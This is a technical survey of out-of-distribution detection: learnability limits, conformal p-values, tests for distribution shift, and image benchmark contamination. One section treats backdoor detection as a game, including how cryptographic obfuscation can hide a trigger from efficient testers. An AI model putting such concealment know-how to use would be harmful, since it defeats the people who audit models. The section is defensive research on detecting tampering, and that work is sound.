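A version of the no-free-lunch theorem shows the difference between uniform and non-uniform learning. Suppose a machine can display 3,000 codes. P is uniform on an unknown 2,000 of them, and Q is uniform on the other 1,000. After 1,000 draws from P, at least 1,000 of its codes remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the codes of Q. If a collection contains problems like this of every size, no fixed sample size brings the expected risk below the smaller of ρ and (1 − ρ)/2 on all of them. A non-uniform learner can keep drawing from P until almost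 every new draw is a code it has already seen.

Given a sample S, the general procedure considers every pair (P, Q) in the collection for which the support of P contains S. It accepts an input only if it lies outside the support of Q in all these pairs. Since the true pair is among them, the procedure never misses an input from Q. Whether it is useful depends on how fast its false-alarm rate falls.

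If the only assumption is that the supports of P and Q are disjoint, the false-alarm rate may never fall. For any number y outside the set S of training readings, some P has a support that includes S but not y, and Q could always produce y. The procedure therefore accepts only the readings in S, and when P is continuous, it flags every new draw from P.

A less cautious learner does no better. Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1] and the learner almost always stops within M readings. Cut a tiny hole in P centred on y, move the lost probability to the reading 3, and let Q always return y. If the hole is much narrower than 1/M, S almost never reveals the change, and the learner behaves as it did before. Let a be the probability that the learner accepts y, averaged over all y between 0 and 1. The average miss rate is then about a and the false-alarm rate about 1 − a, so for some y the risk is at least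 about

ρa + (1 − ρ)(1 − a).

This is at least the smaller of ρ and 1 − ρ, which a detector can achieve without looking at its input. Garov and Chaudhuri state the weaker bound ρ(1 − ρ) because they bound the two kinds of error on different pairs, but even this bound rules out non-uniform learning.

### A counterexample of VC dimension 1

The same construction refutes a conjecture from an earlier version of the work by Fang and colleagues. As Garov and Chaudhuri quote it, the conjecture is that detection is learnable under two conditions. First, G must be learnable in the ordinary supervised sense, which finite VC dimension guarantees. Second, for every pair, some detector in G must come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate.

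In the counterexample, each detector passes the reading 3 and all of [0, 1] except one number y, and flags everything else. (The class as printed also flags 3, which would cause false alarms, but passing it leaves the VC dimension unchanged.) These detectors have VC dimension 1, like the earlier single-point functions. For each P with a hole, the detector that flags the hole's centre is perfect. Yet no learner succeeds, even if it may return any set. If Q always returns the exact centre of the hole, each P has only one possible Q, so the compatibility condition also holds. Compatibility is therefore not enough when there are infinitely many in-distributions.

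When a class contains a perfect detector for every pair, the choice of class is irrelevant only if the learner may return sets outside the class. Garov and Chaudhuri state the claim without this condition, but they prove only that a learner that succeeds with a limited class also succeeds when it may return any set. The converse can fail. Suppose P is the distribution in the running example, Q always returns one unknown number between 0.4 and 0.6, and each detector in G flags exactly one number. G contains a perfect detector for every pair. A learner that may return any set can flag the whole gap, but a learner restricted to G has to guess the number. In the setting of Fang and colleagues, the learner must always return a member of the class.

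### What stronger assumptions buy

Further assumptions about P, Q or the distance between them can make detection learnable:

| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on P? | Learnable with one sample size for every P? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | no | no |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | yes | yes, if the support of P also has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and P or Q has a Hölder-continuous density | yes | yes, if the support of P also has a known maximum width |
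| Disjoint supports, and P has a convex support (two or more dimensions) | no | no |
| Disjoint supports, and P has a convex support and a density (two or more dimensions) | yes | no, even with a known maximum width |

A one-dimensional example shows how a gap between P and Q helps detection. Suppose the support of P lies within [0, 1] and Q produces nothing within 0.1 of that support. A detector that accepts inputs within 0.1 of a training input and rejects all others will reject every input from Q, because every training input lies in the support of P and is therefore more than 0.1 away from anything Q produces.

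We can bound the detector's expected false-alarm rate by dividing [0, 1] into ten cells of width 0.1. If a cell contains a training reading, the detector accepts every reading in that cell, so a new draw can cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no training reading. As with the finite set of inputs, each cell adds at most 1/(en) to the expected false-alarm rate. The total is therefore at most 10/(en) for any distribution P on [0, 1], which is less than 0.004 for n = 1,000.

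The number of cells grows quickly with dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri use cubes whose diagonal is at most τ, so one training point covers its whole cube. Dividing a ten-dimensional unit cube this way for a gap of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁵ cubes, and the same false-alarm bound requires about 10¹⁷ training points. The bound includes every cube that P might occupy, so data concentrated near a curve or surface would need far fewer points.

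If no maximum width is known, the learner can first use the data to find where most of P lies. It draws one point, then 148 more, and takes the ball centered on the first point that extends to the farthest of the others. With probability at least 97.5%, this ball contains at least 97.5% of P. The learner then covers the ball with cubes and calculates how many more points it needs. That number depends on the size of the ball, so no fixed sample size works for every P.

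A wrong value of τ can invalidate the guarantee without any sign of the error in the training data. If Q is uniform on [0.45, 0.55] in the running example, the supports are only 0.05 apart. With the 99 readings considered earlier, a detector that assumes τ = 0.1 accepts every input in the gap except those between 0.492 and 0.608 − 0.1 = 0.508. It misses 84% of the inputs from Q, and more training data would raise this towards 100%. Assuming τ = 0.04 would catch them all, but the false-alarm bound would weaken to 25/(en).

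### Smooth densities and convex supports

A density p is Hölder continuous if |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for fixed positive numbers C and γ. When γ = 1, C limits the slope. If P has such a density and its support is disjoint from that of Q, the density must be low near any point Q can produce. With a slope limit of 10, a cell of width 0.01 that contains a possible reading from Q has a probability of at most 0.05% under P. A learner can therefore accept the cells whose share of the training readings is clearly higher. On [0, 1], the cells it rejects for falling below 0.05% together hold at most 5% of P. Cells of width 0.001 reduce this bound to 0.5%, but estimating so many small probabilities takes more data.

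If Q has the smooth density instead, it can put only a little probability near the support of P. The learner then accepts every sufficiently small cell that contains a training reading, and it accepts at most a few inputs from Q.

If the support of P is convex, a different detector can be used, which accepts the convex hull of S. The support contains this hull, so the detector never misses an input from Q. On a line, this works with a fixed sample size, because new draws rarely fall outside the range of a large sample. In the plane, it can fail however large the sample is. Suppose P puts 99% of its probability on a circle and spreads the rest over the disc inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at training points, so the detector flags at least 99% of new draws.

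Requiring P to have a density rules this out, because the boundary of a convex set has no volume. Under this assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri use halfspace depth to prove that the hull eventually covers almost all of P. As n grows, the hull comes to include every point whose depth exceeds a level that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n. But in an image-sized Gaussian, nearly every draw has a depth of around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, and cutting off the far tail to leave room for Q would barely change that. Covering most of this distribution would take something like 10⁶⁶⁹ training points, even though it counts as non-uniformly learnable.

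### Which assumptions training data could refute

S contains no draws from Q, so it can never refute an assumption about Q alone or about how far Q is from P, such as disjoint supports, the gap τ or a smooth density for Q. It also can't refute the assumption that G contains a perfect detector, unless every detector in G raises false alarms on P.

Training data can more easily refute assumptions about P. A single training reading of 1.2 refutes the claim that the support lies within [0, 1]. A sample can also be strong evidence against every distribution on a finite list. If P is assumed to have a density, an exact repeat would in theory refute that assumption, but digital instruments round their readings, so repeats occur even when the measured quantity has a density.

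A statistical test can reject an assumed limit on the density's slope. In the running example, 10,000 readings would include about 625 between 0.35 and 0.4 and none between 0.4 and 0.45. If the slope were at most 10 and the second interval had a low enough probability to explain its lack of readings, the expected number in the first would be below 200. The test would therefore reject a limit of 10, but the readings would be compatible with a sufficiently large limit.

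A finite sample cannot prove that a distribution's support is not convex. The support in the running example is not convex, but no finite sample from it can rule out a distribution that has a convex support and gives the gap a tiny probability. A larger sample only lowers the upper bound on that probability.

The most important assumption, disjoint supports, is also doubtful for other reasons. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that overlap between in-distribution and OOD data is possible in every real-world dataset. The assumption must therefore be justified by knowledge of the application, although the proof doesn't show that overlap occurs in any particular one. The paper also proves that a detector trained without labels fails if its training task uses only information that is independent of the labels. For example, a network that has learned only to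 recognise the colours of road signs may keep no information about their shapes, and then it can't detect a new shape.

Knowledge from outside S can make some of these assumptions testable. If a technician knows that a reading of 0.5 always indicates a fault, a training reading of 0.45 refutes the assumption of a 0.1 gap. Training readings of 0.39 and 0.61 would refute convexity, because 0.5, which is known to be OOD, lies between them.

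## What can be tested from one input, from a batch and from a model

Once a system is in use, a tester has more to work with than S, and the possible guarantees depend on what else is available. With a single new input, the tester can limit false alarms. With a batch of unlabelled inputs, the tester can limit a classifier's error on Q. With a trained model and an input, the tester can check whether someone has altered the model's answer to that input.

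### One input, with P known exactly

Suppose a tester knows the training distribution P exactly and flags a single input x if its score φ(x) is below a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for almost any score, there is some distribution Q other than P that this test can't distinguish from P better than guessing, whatever the cut-off.

The proof constructs Q by drawing an input from P and replacing it with one that has the same score, chosen with different probabilities than under P. Scores then have the same distribution under Q as under P, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, and the AUROC is 50%. The construction requires only a set of scores, with positive probability under P, for which P spreads its probability over more than one input per score.

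For example, let P be the standard normal distribution and let the score be the log-density, −x²/2 − ½ log(2π). The score depends only on x², so x and −x have the same score. Let Q be the positive half of the same bell curve, with twice the density. An instrument that has stopped recording minus signs would produce Q. A cut-off that flags everything more than 1.96 from zero flags 5% of both P and Q. The typical-set test also fails to distinguish Q from P, because its score is a function of the density.

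A larger sample doesn't help a tester who keeps only the densities, because the densities have the same distribution under P and Q. Keeping the signs would help a lot, because a long run of positive numbers is very unlikely under P.

Using x itself as the score, with higher values more suspicious, gives an AUROC of 75% against this Q. The construction doesn't apply to this score, because no two inputs have the same score. But it does apply to the verdict once the tester fixes a cut-off, because many inputs then get the same verdict. For example, if the rule flags everything above 1.645, a Q that puts 5% of its probability between 1.645 and 1.7 and the rest between 0 and 0.1 is very unlike P, yet the rule flags 5% of inputs from each.

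The out-distributions that a detector misses may be ones that nobody expects to encounter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores makes sense only after specifying which out-distributions matter.

### Conformal p-values

Controlling false alarms is much easier, and a tester can do it without knowing P. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the available data into two parts. They use one part to build a score s, with lower values for stranger inputs, and keep the other n examples for calibration. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

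u(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score of at most s(x)) / (n + 1).

With 99 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The input x receives it if x scores below all of them. If x comes from P, then x and the calibration examples are 100 independent draws from the same distribution, so x has a 1% chance of scoring lowest. Similarly, flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, or less if scores can tie. This is true for any P and any score, even a bad one.

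But a test with a bad score can miss out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose the sensor in the running example has supplied 99 readings for training and 99 for calibration. If the score falls with distance from the nearest training reading, 0.5 almost certainly gets a p-value of 0.01. If the score falls with distance from 0.5, then 0.5 has the highest possible score and gets a p-value of 1, while 1.2 still gets 0.01. Both tests have the same guarantee about false alarms. Conformal p-values don't fix the log-density from the half bell curve either, because they would flag 5% of P and 5% of Q.

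The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, whereas a user normally has only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result on how the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. If no scores tie, the rate for a given set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is (n + 1) times the cut-off, rounded down. With 99 calibration examples and a cut-off of 0.05, the rate averages 5% but exceeds 10% for about 2.5% of calibration sets. With a cut-off of 0.01, the rate exceeds 2% for about 14% of sets.

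Bates and colleagues therefore offer adjusted p-values that are valid at every cut-off at once for, say, 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment makes detection harder because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration examples, it raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

Testing many inputs against one calibration set makes their p-values dependent, because an unrepresentative set distorts them all. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into a single test of a whole batch, assumes that they are independent. In large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, its false-alarm rate is about 20% instead of the intended 5%.

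Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite the dependence between the p-values. It flags the inputs with the lowest p-values, choosing the cut-off from the whole list, and limits the expected share of ordinary inputs among those it flags. But it needs enough calibration data. With 99 calibration examples, no p-value can be below 0.01, so for 1,000 test inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure must flag either at least 100 inputs or none. It would therefore usually miss a single strange input in the batch.

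### Testing whether a classifier will work on a batch

A classifier two-sample test can show that a batch comes from a different distribution, but not whether the difference matters. Directly testing whether two distributions are close can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans et al.) instead tests whether a classifier will work on Q.

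The learner receives examples from P with labels from some f* in F, along with unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier h. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the error of h under Q is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Without the completeness requirement, a learner could be sound by rejecting every batch. This learner accepts or rejects the batch as a whole, whereas a PQ learner abstains on individual inputs.

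The definition doesn't require the learner to accept or reject a Q that differs from P but on which h would still do well. A good algorithm often accepts such a Q. In the earlier example of 99 sensor readings, the highest reading with label 0 was 0.392 and the lowest with label 1 was 0.608. A simple test returns the threshold at 0.5 and rejects the batch if more than 5% of its inputs fall between those two readings. All thresholds that fit the training data give the same labels outside that gap, so if the true rule is a threshold, the error on an accepted batch is at most 5%.

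This test accepts a batch from the sensor stuck at 0.2 and a batch that is uniform on [1.1, 1.3], but it rejects a batch from the sensor stuck at 0.5. A good two-sample test would reject all three.

### An algorithm for halfspaces

The same idea works in many dimensions. Let P be the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let F contain the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Each is determined by a unit vector v, and labels x by the sign of v·x. The algorithm has five steps:

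1. Set a small distance ε′ = ε^(3/2)/(10√d).
2. Find a unit vector v̂ that classifies the training examples correctly.
3. Let C be the set of all unit vectors within ε′ of v̂. With enough training data, C very probably contains the true vector.
4. For each test input x, find the largest and smallest values of v·x over all v in C. If their signs differ, the label of x is in doubt.
5. Reject if more than ¾ε of the test inputs are in doubt. Otherwise, accept and classify with v̂.

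The algorithm is sound because v̂ and the true vector give the same label to every input that isn't in doubt. So at most a fraction ¾ε of the test inputs can have the wrong label, and the remaining ¼ε allows for the difference between the batch and Q. The number of training examples the algorithm needs grows only as (d/ε)^(3/2), apart from a logarithmic factor.

An input x can be in doubt only if it lies very close to the boundary, with |v̂·x| at most ε′ times the length of x. With d = 100 and ε = 10%, ε′ is about 0.0003, and only about 0.25% of draws from P lie that close. The cut-off is 7.5%, so a batch from P will almost certainly pass.

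Doubling every test input moves nearly all of them to a region where P has almost no probability, but it doesn't change the sign of any v·x or the algorithm's decision. Keeping only the half of P where the first coordinate is positive, like the half bell curve, at most doubles the share of inputs in doubt, to 0.5%. The algorithm is right to accept both shifts, because v̂ still classifies almost all of the inputs correctly. If the test inputs all lie on the boundary of v̂, they are all in doubt and the algorithm rejects them.

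The method fails when the boundary may lie anywhere. In 100 dimensions, a boundary at distance 10 from the origin cuts off a probability of about 10⁻²³, so every training label will be the same and we can't infer the boundary's direction from the data. About half of all draws from P lie more than 10 from the origin, and any one of them could be on the far side of the boundary, so the disagreement region would contain about half of P.

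For such one-sided problems, Klivans and colleagues return a classifier that gives every input the same label. They compare averages of products of coordinates in the test batch with the known values for the Gaussian. If the averages match up to a certain degree, few test inputs can lie far out in any direction. The running time is d raised to a power of order log(1/ε). This test is less tolerant of harmless shifts and would reject a batch of doubled inputs, even though almost none of them would cross a boundary at distance 10.

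### Limits of batch tests

Completeness means that the learner must accept when only the labels have changed. If the sensor's pass mark moves from 0.5 to 0.3 and the readings keep the same distribution, the learner must still accept, even though the threshold at 0.5 now mislabels 12.5% of the readings. Klivans and colleagues use the extreme case, in which every label flips, to prove that no learner can guarantee an error much below λ, the smallest total error that any function in F achieves on P and Q together.

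Some classes also need very large samples even if f* belongs to F and never changes. One is the class of monotone functions on d-bit strings, for which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. If P is uniform and both ε and δ are at most 0.1, any learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples once d is large enough. At d = 1,000, that expression is about a trillion. The same bound holds for convex sets under a Gaussian P. Ordinary learning is far more efficient for both classes, with a running time whose exponent grows roughly as √d.

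Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that batch testing and PQ learning are equivalent when an algorithm must work for every P. Their proof starts from a learner that usually accepts m draws from P but often rejects m draws from Q. Suppose its acceptance rate is 99% for P and 49% for Q. Replacing the draws from P with draws from Q one at a time takes m steps, so at least one step lowers the acceptance rate by 0.5/m or more. Fixing the other m − 1 inputs at suitable values then turns the learner into a detector for a single input. For m = 1,000, this detector is guaranteed to flag draws from Q only 0.05 percentage points more often than draws from P.

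Another algorithm combines many of these weak detectors and splits the input space into regions. In some regions, the original learner accepts and supplies a classifier. In others, nearly all the inputs come from Q, so the algorithm abstains. In the rest, nearly all come from P, so wrong labels add little to the error under Q. The result is a PQ learner. The original learner has to work for every P because it is run on a different distribution in each region.

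### Discrepancy, noise and tolerance

Most later work relies on a version of the divergence that fixes one of the two classifiers being compared. For a given classifier h, the localized discrepancy is

disc_h(P, Q) = sup over f in F of [Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f)].

When h is the threshold at 0.5, this is 0.75 for the sensor stuck at 0.2 and 1 for the sensor stuck at 0.5, whereas the divergence that lets both classifiers vary gave the two sensors the same value. But 0.75 is still high for a harmless shift, because f can be a threshold that the training labels rule out.

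*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provably efficient tests for this quantity. The paper's learners accept whole classes of test distributions, not only P. They also separate training from testing, so a user can train h once and then check each new batch in polynomial time. One such test averages h(x) times products of the coordinates of x, and rejects if any average differs too much between training and test data. It works when each function in F lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average difference under P is small.

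*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* changes what acceptance means when labels are noisy. It requires that, for every f in F,

Q(h ≠ f) ≤ (training error of f) + ε.

A learner can check this condition without test labels. If the condition holds, the error under Q is at most λ + ε. The usual guarantee also adds the lowest training error in F. If the best function in F is wrong 5% of the time and the distribution doesn't shift, λ is 10%, so the usual guarantee is 15% + ε and the new one is 10% + ε.

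The stronger guarantee requires a lot of computation. For halfspaces and a Gaussian P, the best known running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε². The paper proves that any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages needs a running time of d raised to a power of at least order 1/ε.

The paper also relates the necessary sample size to how well F can fit random labels. Suppose F can fit random labels on m draws from a continuous P, and let Q be uniform on m such draws. A batch much smaller than √m rarely contains a repeat, so it looks like a fresh sample from P and the learner must accept it. But the functions in F can behave very differently on those m points than on P as a whole. The learner therefore needs at least on the order of √m examples.

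Completeness as defined so far is a weak promise in practice, since a real test distribution hardly ever equals P exactly. A tolerant learner must also accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q (without the factor of 2) is at most some ν. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives a tolerant learner whose error is at most

λ_Q + (λ_P + best training error)/(ν + ε) + 2ν + 2ε,

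where λ_P and λ_Q are the two parts of λ, the errors under P and under Q. With no label noise, ν = 5% and ε = 1%, the bound is 12%. If λ_P and the best training error are each 0.5%, the second term adds almost 17 percentage points, so a little noise more than doubles the bound.

### A model and one input

A model's weights alone give little information about P. A threshold classifier has one parameter, t, and t = 0.5 is compatible with training readings from almost anywhere on the line. *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, a forum post about neural networks, proposes nudging the input and measuring how much a hidden layer's output changes, on the theory that networks compress unfamiliar inputs. The method has no guarantee, and a commenter objected that a network could reasonably change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others.

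A guarantee is possible for a narrower question. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that alters its output on a particular input, the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn backdoor detection into a game about two functions:

1. An adversary chooses P and a function f in F.
2. Chance draws an input x* from P.
3. The adversary sees x* and chooses f* in F such that P(f* ≠ f) ≤ ε but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).
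4. The tester receives either f with a fresh draw from P, or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The tester can read the function's full description and use it to label any number of draws from P. The adversary knows the tester's method. Because x* comes from P, comparing it with the training data won't help. The tester has to determine whether the function behaves strangely at x*.

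If the tester has unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is now the VC dimension of F and Θ hides constant factors. The tester can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and only then.

Suppose f is the threshold at 0.5 in the running example and ε is 1%. If x* is 0.2, the adversary has no legal f*, because any threshold that changes the label of 0.2 also changes the labels of at least a quarter of P. A legal f* exists only if x* is within 0.008 of the gap, which happens 2% of the time. A tester that always answers "unaltered" loses only if a legal f* exists and the tester receives the altered pair, so it wins 99% of the time.

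For a general class, the tester relearns the function from small samples and takes a vote:

1. Label slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) draws from P with the given function.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of the given input, with a prediction rule whose error rate is at most d divided by one more than the number of examples.
3. Repeat with fresh draws many times.
4. Report an alteration if most of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

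Each sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of missing every input where f and f* differ. When it misses them all, its labels match f, so the prediction for x* will usually be f(x*), not f*(x*). With enough votes, the tester's chance of losing is at most about 15dε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01%, this bound is 1.5%. For d = one million, it falls to 10% only if the adversary changes less than one input in 150 million.

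The dependence on d is unavoidable. Let P be uniform on 1,000 points that F can label in every possible way, let f be a random labelling, and let f* differ from f only at x*. Flipping one label of a random labelling gives another random labelling, so the tester can only guess, even though ε is 0.1%.

x* must also be drawn at random after the adversary has chosen f. Suppose the functions are those that equal 1 at a single point, and P is uniform over a very large set of inputs. If the adversary could see x* first, it could choose an f that equals 1 only at x* and an f* that equals 1 only at some other random point. Whether or not the function had been altered, the tester would then receive a function that equals 1 at a random point, along with an unrelated input. When f is chosen first, the tester wins almost every time by reporting an alteration whenever the function equals 1 at the given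 input.

The disagreement definition flags every input for this class at any reasonable tolerance. The tester in the game does much better because it can examine a particular function and because the adversary had to make its change at a random place.

Christiano and colleagues also consider testers with limited computing time. The prediction rule in step 2 takes exponential time, but any efficient learning algorithm can replace it. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The adversary can hide the one input that the altered circuit treats differently by using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code doesn't reveal how it works.

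Decision trees are easier to test than the general method suggests. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf with a label. If P is uniform, a leaf reached after k bits receives a 2⁻ᵏ share of the inputs. A change that affects very few inputs therefore requires a very deep leaf in f or f*. A random input rarely reaches such a leaf in f. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reading 30 or more bits is less than one in a million. The tester can count the bits read and report an alteration if there are too many, without drawing samples from P.

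The theorem guarantees nothing about inputs that P never produces. The thresholds at 0.45 and 0.55 agree on every input that P produces, so a tester who receives one of them along with the input 0.5 cannot tell which was the original.

### What each test assumes and certifies

| Test | What the tester has | Main assumptions | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | one input, a score and calibration examples | calibration examples and ordinary inputs are independent draws from P | a limit on false alarms, averaged over calibration sets |
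| Testable learning with distribution shift | labelled examples from P and a batch from Q | F contains the true rule, and the rule doesn't change; efficient algorithms also restrict P | if it accepts, a limit on the error under Q |
| Backdoor detection | a function, one input and draws from P | both functions belong to F and differ on at most ε of P; the trigger is a random draw from P | a limit on the chance of a wrong verdict |

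The conformal and batch tests can disagree about the sensor's readings. A conformal test based on distance from the training readings flags each reading of 1.2, but the batch test accepts a whole run of them because every threshold that fits the training data gives them the same label. Readings of 0.5 fail both tests. A sensor stuck at 0.2 will usually pass both. The labels are still correct, but detecting the fault would require testing whether the readings as a group still follow P.

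## What image and language-model benchmarks show

Most experiments on image detectors define an image as OOD if it contains no object from any of the classifier's classes, not even in the background. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) states this definition for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. The definition doesn't refer to P or a function class.

This unseen-class definition can classify inputs very differently from the others. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs learns only from photographs. A pencil sketch of a cat is in-distribution because it shows a cat, although P never produces sketches and even a crude detector could flag them. A photo of a fox, taken in the same garden with the same camera as the training photos, is OOD. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard names for these two changes. The sketch is an example of covariate shift,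 where the images change but the rule that labels them does not, and the fox is an example of semantic shift, where the test labels never occur in training.

On the line, none of the four test points is OOD in this sense, because each has the label 0 or 1 and the training data include both. If readings above 1.1 had a third label of their own, 1.2 would be OOD in this sense, but still not under the disagreement definition.

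In principle, the unseen-class definition avoids the error that overlap causes, because an image either shows one of the classes or doesn't, but applying it requires deciding what each class name covers. One of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, the usual training set in these experiments, is the orangutan. The class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species, but the class also lists the plain word "orangutan", so Bitterwolf and colleagues do not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD. They do count the northern elephant seal, which lacks the external ears of a sea lion, another ImageNet-1k class.

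### ImageNet objects in the OOD test sets

OOD test sets often fail to meet the definition. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each dataset commonly used as OOD data for ImageNet-1k and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1k class, excluding unclear images.

| Test set | Contents | Share showing an ImageNet-1k class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
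| SSB, easy part | other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard part | other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | other ImageNet classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | other ImageNet classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | classes from an older ImageNet list | 26.9% |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | other ImageNet classes | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photos | 4.9% |
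| iNaturalist plants | plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. Places has a category for hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. In other cases, a particular photo happens to include an ImageNet object, such as a table knife next to a plate, or a striped texture that belongs to a zebra. Removing overlapping categories doesn't remove these photos. A version of Textures without four such categories still had ImageNet objects in 20% of its images.

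To compare detectors, researchers usually set each detector's cut-off so that it accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, then measure the share of OOD images it also accepts. A lower share is better. Researchers call this share the false-positive rate because they treat "in-distribution" as the positive verdict. When the task is described as flagging OOD images, the same number is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

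Contamination limits how low this score can go. A detector that rejected every genuine OOD image in Places would still have a false-positive rate of about 57% if it accepted 95% of the images that show ImageNet classes. Contamination can also penalise better networks. In one photo of a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet class, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, which the benchmark counts as an error. ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, labelled the photo "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the benchmark counts the photo as correctly rejected.

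Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect on two common detectors, one based on the network's confidence in its top class and the other on the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's features (the outputs of the network's last hidden layer) lie from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how much features normally vary in each direction. Cleaning the Species sample lowered the false-positive rate by 25.6 percentage points for the confidence detector and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller than it was.

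Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image, using a network's top five predictions as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and dropped any image they were unsure about. They did not choose the 64 classes at random, because there is no way to sample randomly from everything a classifier might be given. They also doubt that a "true" out-distribution exists, and recommend reporting results for each class separately.

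Individual results vary widely. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, the best combination on average, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to classify as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. Some combinations also failed on artificial images that look nothing like photographs of objects. With the same detector, another network, ConvNeXt, accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the transformer rejected them all.

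### OOD images in the ImageNet validation set

In-distribution test sets can also contain images that show none of the in-distribution classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 images of the ImageNet-1k validation set, which experimenters use as in-distribution test data. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images showed no ImageNet-1k class.

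A benchmark from September 2026 makes use of these mistakes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, started from 2,597 validation images that the relabelling had not assigned to any class. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. For each image, new annotators had:

- a description written by the language model GPT-5.4;
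- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original label;
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the classes that people often confuse with the original label.

Two annotators judged each image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three then agreed. An image counted as OOD only if they could also name what it showed. This left 655 OOD images showing 522 different things. Another 962 turned out to show an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 197 contained a valid class. If the images that received a class were labeled correctly, the true share of OOD images in the validation set is between 1.3% and 3.3%, a little below the 3.8% that Volkov and colleagues report.

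Detectors do far worse on these images than on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of their supervised networks, and took the best one for each test set:

| Test set | Lowest false-positive rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD (not cleaned) | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

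With only 655 images, chance could move the 65.0% by up to about 4 points either way, far too little to explain the gap. A larger network, DINOv3-7B, did only slightly better, at 64.4%.

These images are difficult partly because they got into ImageNet only after human checkers accepted them as members of an ImageNet class, so they tend to resemble one. For example, an image of a Denison barb, a small aquarium fish, was originally labeled "electric ray". ImageNet's collectors searched the web for class names, and the mistake probably happened because the fish is also called a torpedo barb and the electric ray is also called a torpedo.

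Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest another reason. NINCO and similar sets take their OOD images from other sources, so a detector may pick up differences in photographic style that have nothing to do with class. Fi-ImageNet-1k lacks these style differences. The scores don't show how much each reason contributes, but if style matters, the 16.9% on NINCO partly reflects covariate shift.

The unseen-class definition also classifies the benchmark's images differently from every definition based on P. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that the same procedure produced ImageNet's training and validation sets, although Volkov and colleagues cite later work that found a shift between them. If P is whatever this procedure produces, all 655 images are draws from P. A detector that flagged every image like them would raise false alarms on at least 1.3% of P, and the benchmark would count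 each one as a correct detection. The training set probably contains similar mistakes. At the same rate, its roughly 1.3 million images would include about 17,000 of them, and a network trained on barbs mislabelled as electric rays could be expected to give a new barb the same label.

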